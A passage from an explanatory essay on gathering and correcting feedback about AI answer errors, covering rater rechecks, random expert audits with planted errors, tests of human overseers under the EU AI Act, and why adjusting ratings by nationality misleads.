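| Sound answers flagged | 38 of 950 | 215 of 950 |

The developer learns of 19 more errors but has to deal with 177 more false alarms. Radiologists once faced a similar problem and were told to look at all the images with a low criterion first, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high criterion. For AI answers, a second rater could do the re-examination, as in *JuICE*, and would recheck 254 answers instead of 1,000.

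If people answer a question before seeing the AI's answer, the developer can compare the two, and nobody has to object to the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent judgments from people and AI improves accuracy. But writing an answer usually takes longer than checking one, and the method doesn't help where raters don't know the subject.

Local interviewers can bring out complaints that people never put on a form. The best evidence is that Indian students criticised a website more freely to an Indian interviewer, though there were only sixteen of them. Experienced interviewers don't necessarily hear more criticism. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite one study in which people agreed more with experienced interviewers and another that found no effect. Interviews are also slow, and a local interviewer may outrank the people interviewed. Interviews are better for learning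 what kinds of problems people have than for counting errors.

### Checking a random sample

Audits don't depend on users to report errors, because the developer draws conversations at random and has experts check each one. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reviewed a medical AI's responses and reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of them.

An audit doesn't have to be large. In the earlier invented example, country A had an error rate of 5% and country B had 10%, but country B produced fewer reports. Auditing about 430 conversations from each country would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if the auditors caught every error. At ten minutes per conversation, that is about 140 hours of work. The developer could also estimate the share of errors that users report, by dividing the number of reports by the estimated number of errors,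 and use it to interpret later reports.

Auditors vary in how well they spot errors and how readily they report them, so a developer should test them with planted errors too. They also need to know the local language and customs. Users may object to strangers reading their conversations.

The people who oversee AI professionally need testing, as does the AI itself. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways of checking whether oversight satisfies the European Union's AI Act. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that overseers have had training and have a stop button, or researchers can test whether overseers detect wrong outputs and override them. The checklist is easy to use, but a bank clerk who would never contradict the manager could pass it. A test could reveal the clerk's unwillingness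 to object if the manager received any objections, as in real work. But testing would take expertise and might need repeating whenever the system or the staff changed.

### Why nationality is a poor correction

Adjusting feedback by country would wrongly change the ratings of many people who don't hold back criticism. For example, a developer that found fewer objections from Filipino raters might count each objection one and a half times, or subtract half a star from all their ratings. This would be easy, since the developer already knows where its raters live.

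Suppose raters in one country are half a star too generous on average, with a standard deviation of one star between individuals. Taking half a star off everyone's ratings would correct the average. But if generosity follows a bell curve, this correction would leave about 40% of the raters further from neutral than before, including all those who were already too strict.

In a study that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite, country characteristics explained 63% of the differences between countries in acquiescence and 75% of those in extreme responding. Social and demographic characteristics explained only about 1% to 5% of the differences between individuals.

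A national correction would also reflect much besides culture. Landrine and Corral (2014), in *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities*, warn that researchers can't attribute a gap between ethnic groups to ethnicity while they leave its many correlates unmeasured. Even adjusting for income may not suffice, because the same 30,000 dollars might support one person or five. Likewise, two raters on the same wage may face very different risks if they annoy a client. The correction would treat this job insecurity as a cultural trait, and would become wrong once the developer improved the contracts.

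Giving Group B's flags extra weight also cannot recover the objections its members never made. They flagged the most obvious errors and left the subtle ones alone, so the extra weight would only make the obvious errors and the group's few false alarms more prominent.

The most serious problem is that some approval is sincere. If raters in Jakarta like a formal, respectful answer and raters in Chicago find it stiff, neither group is wrong. A developer that discounted the Indonesian ratings as deference would train the model towards American taste while believing it had removed a bias. Testing raters with planted factual errors helps avoid this, because whether higher interest rates forced inflation up doesn't depend on taste. On questions of tone or values, the developer can report each group's preferences separately instead of correcting one group to match another.

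Developers can still use nationality to decide where to run an audit or which languages need better instructions. They may also give more weight to raters from a country that has many users but few raters, which corrects for underrepresentation without assuming anything about the raters' honesty. Corrections for leniency, however, should be based on each rater's own judgments. For a new rater with few judgments, the model can start from the average of the whole pool, though the estimate will be rougher until more judgments come in.
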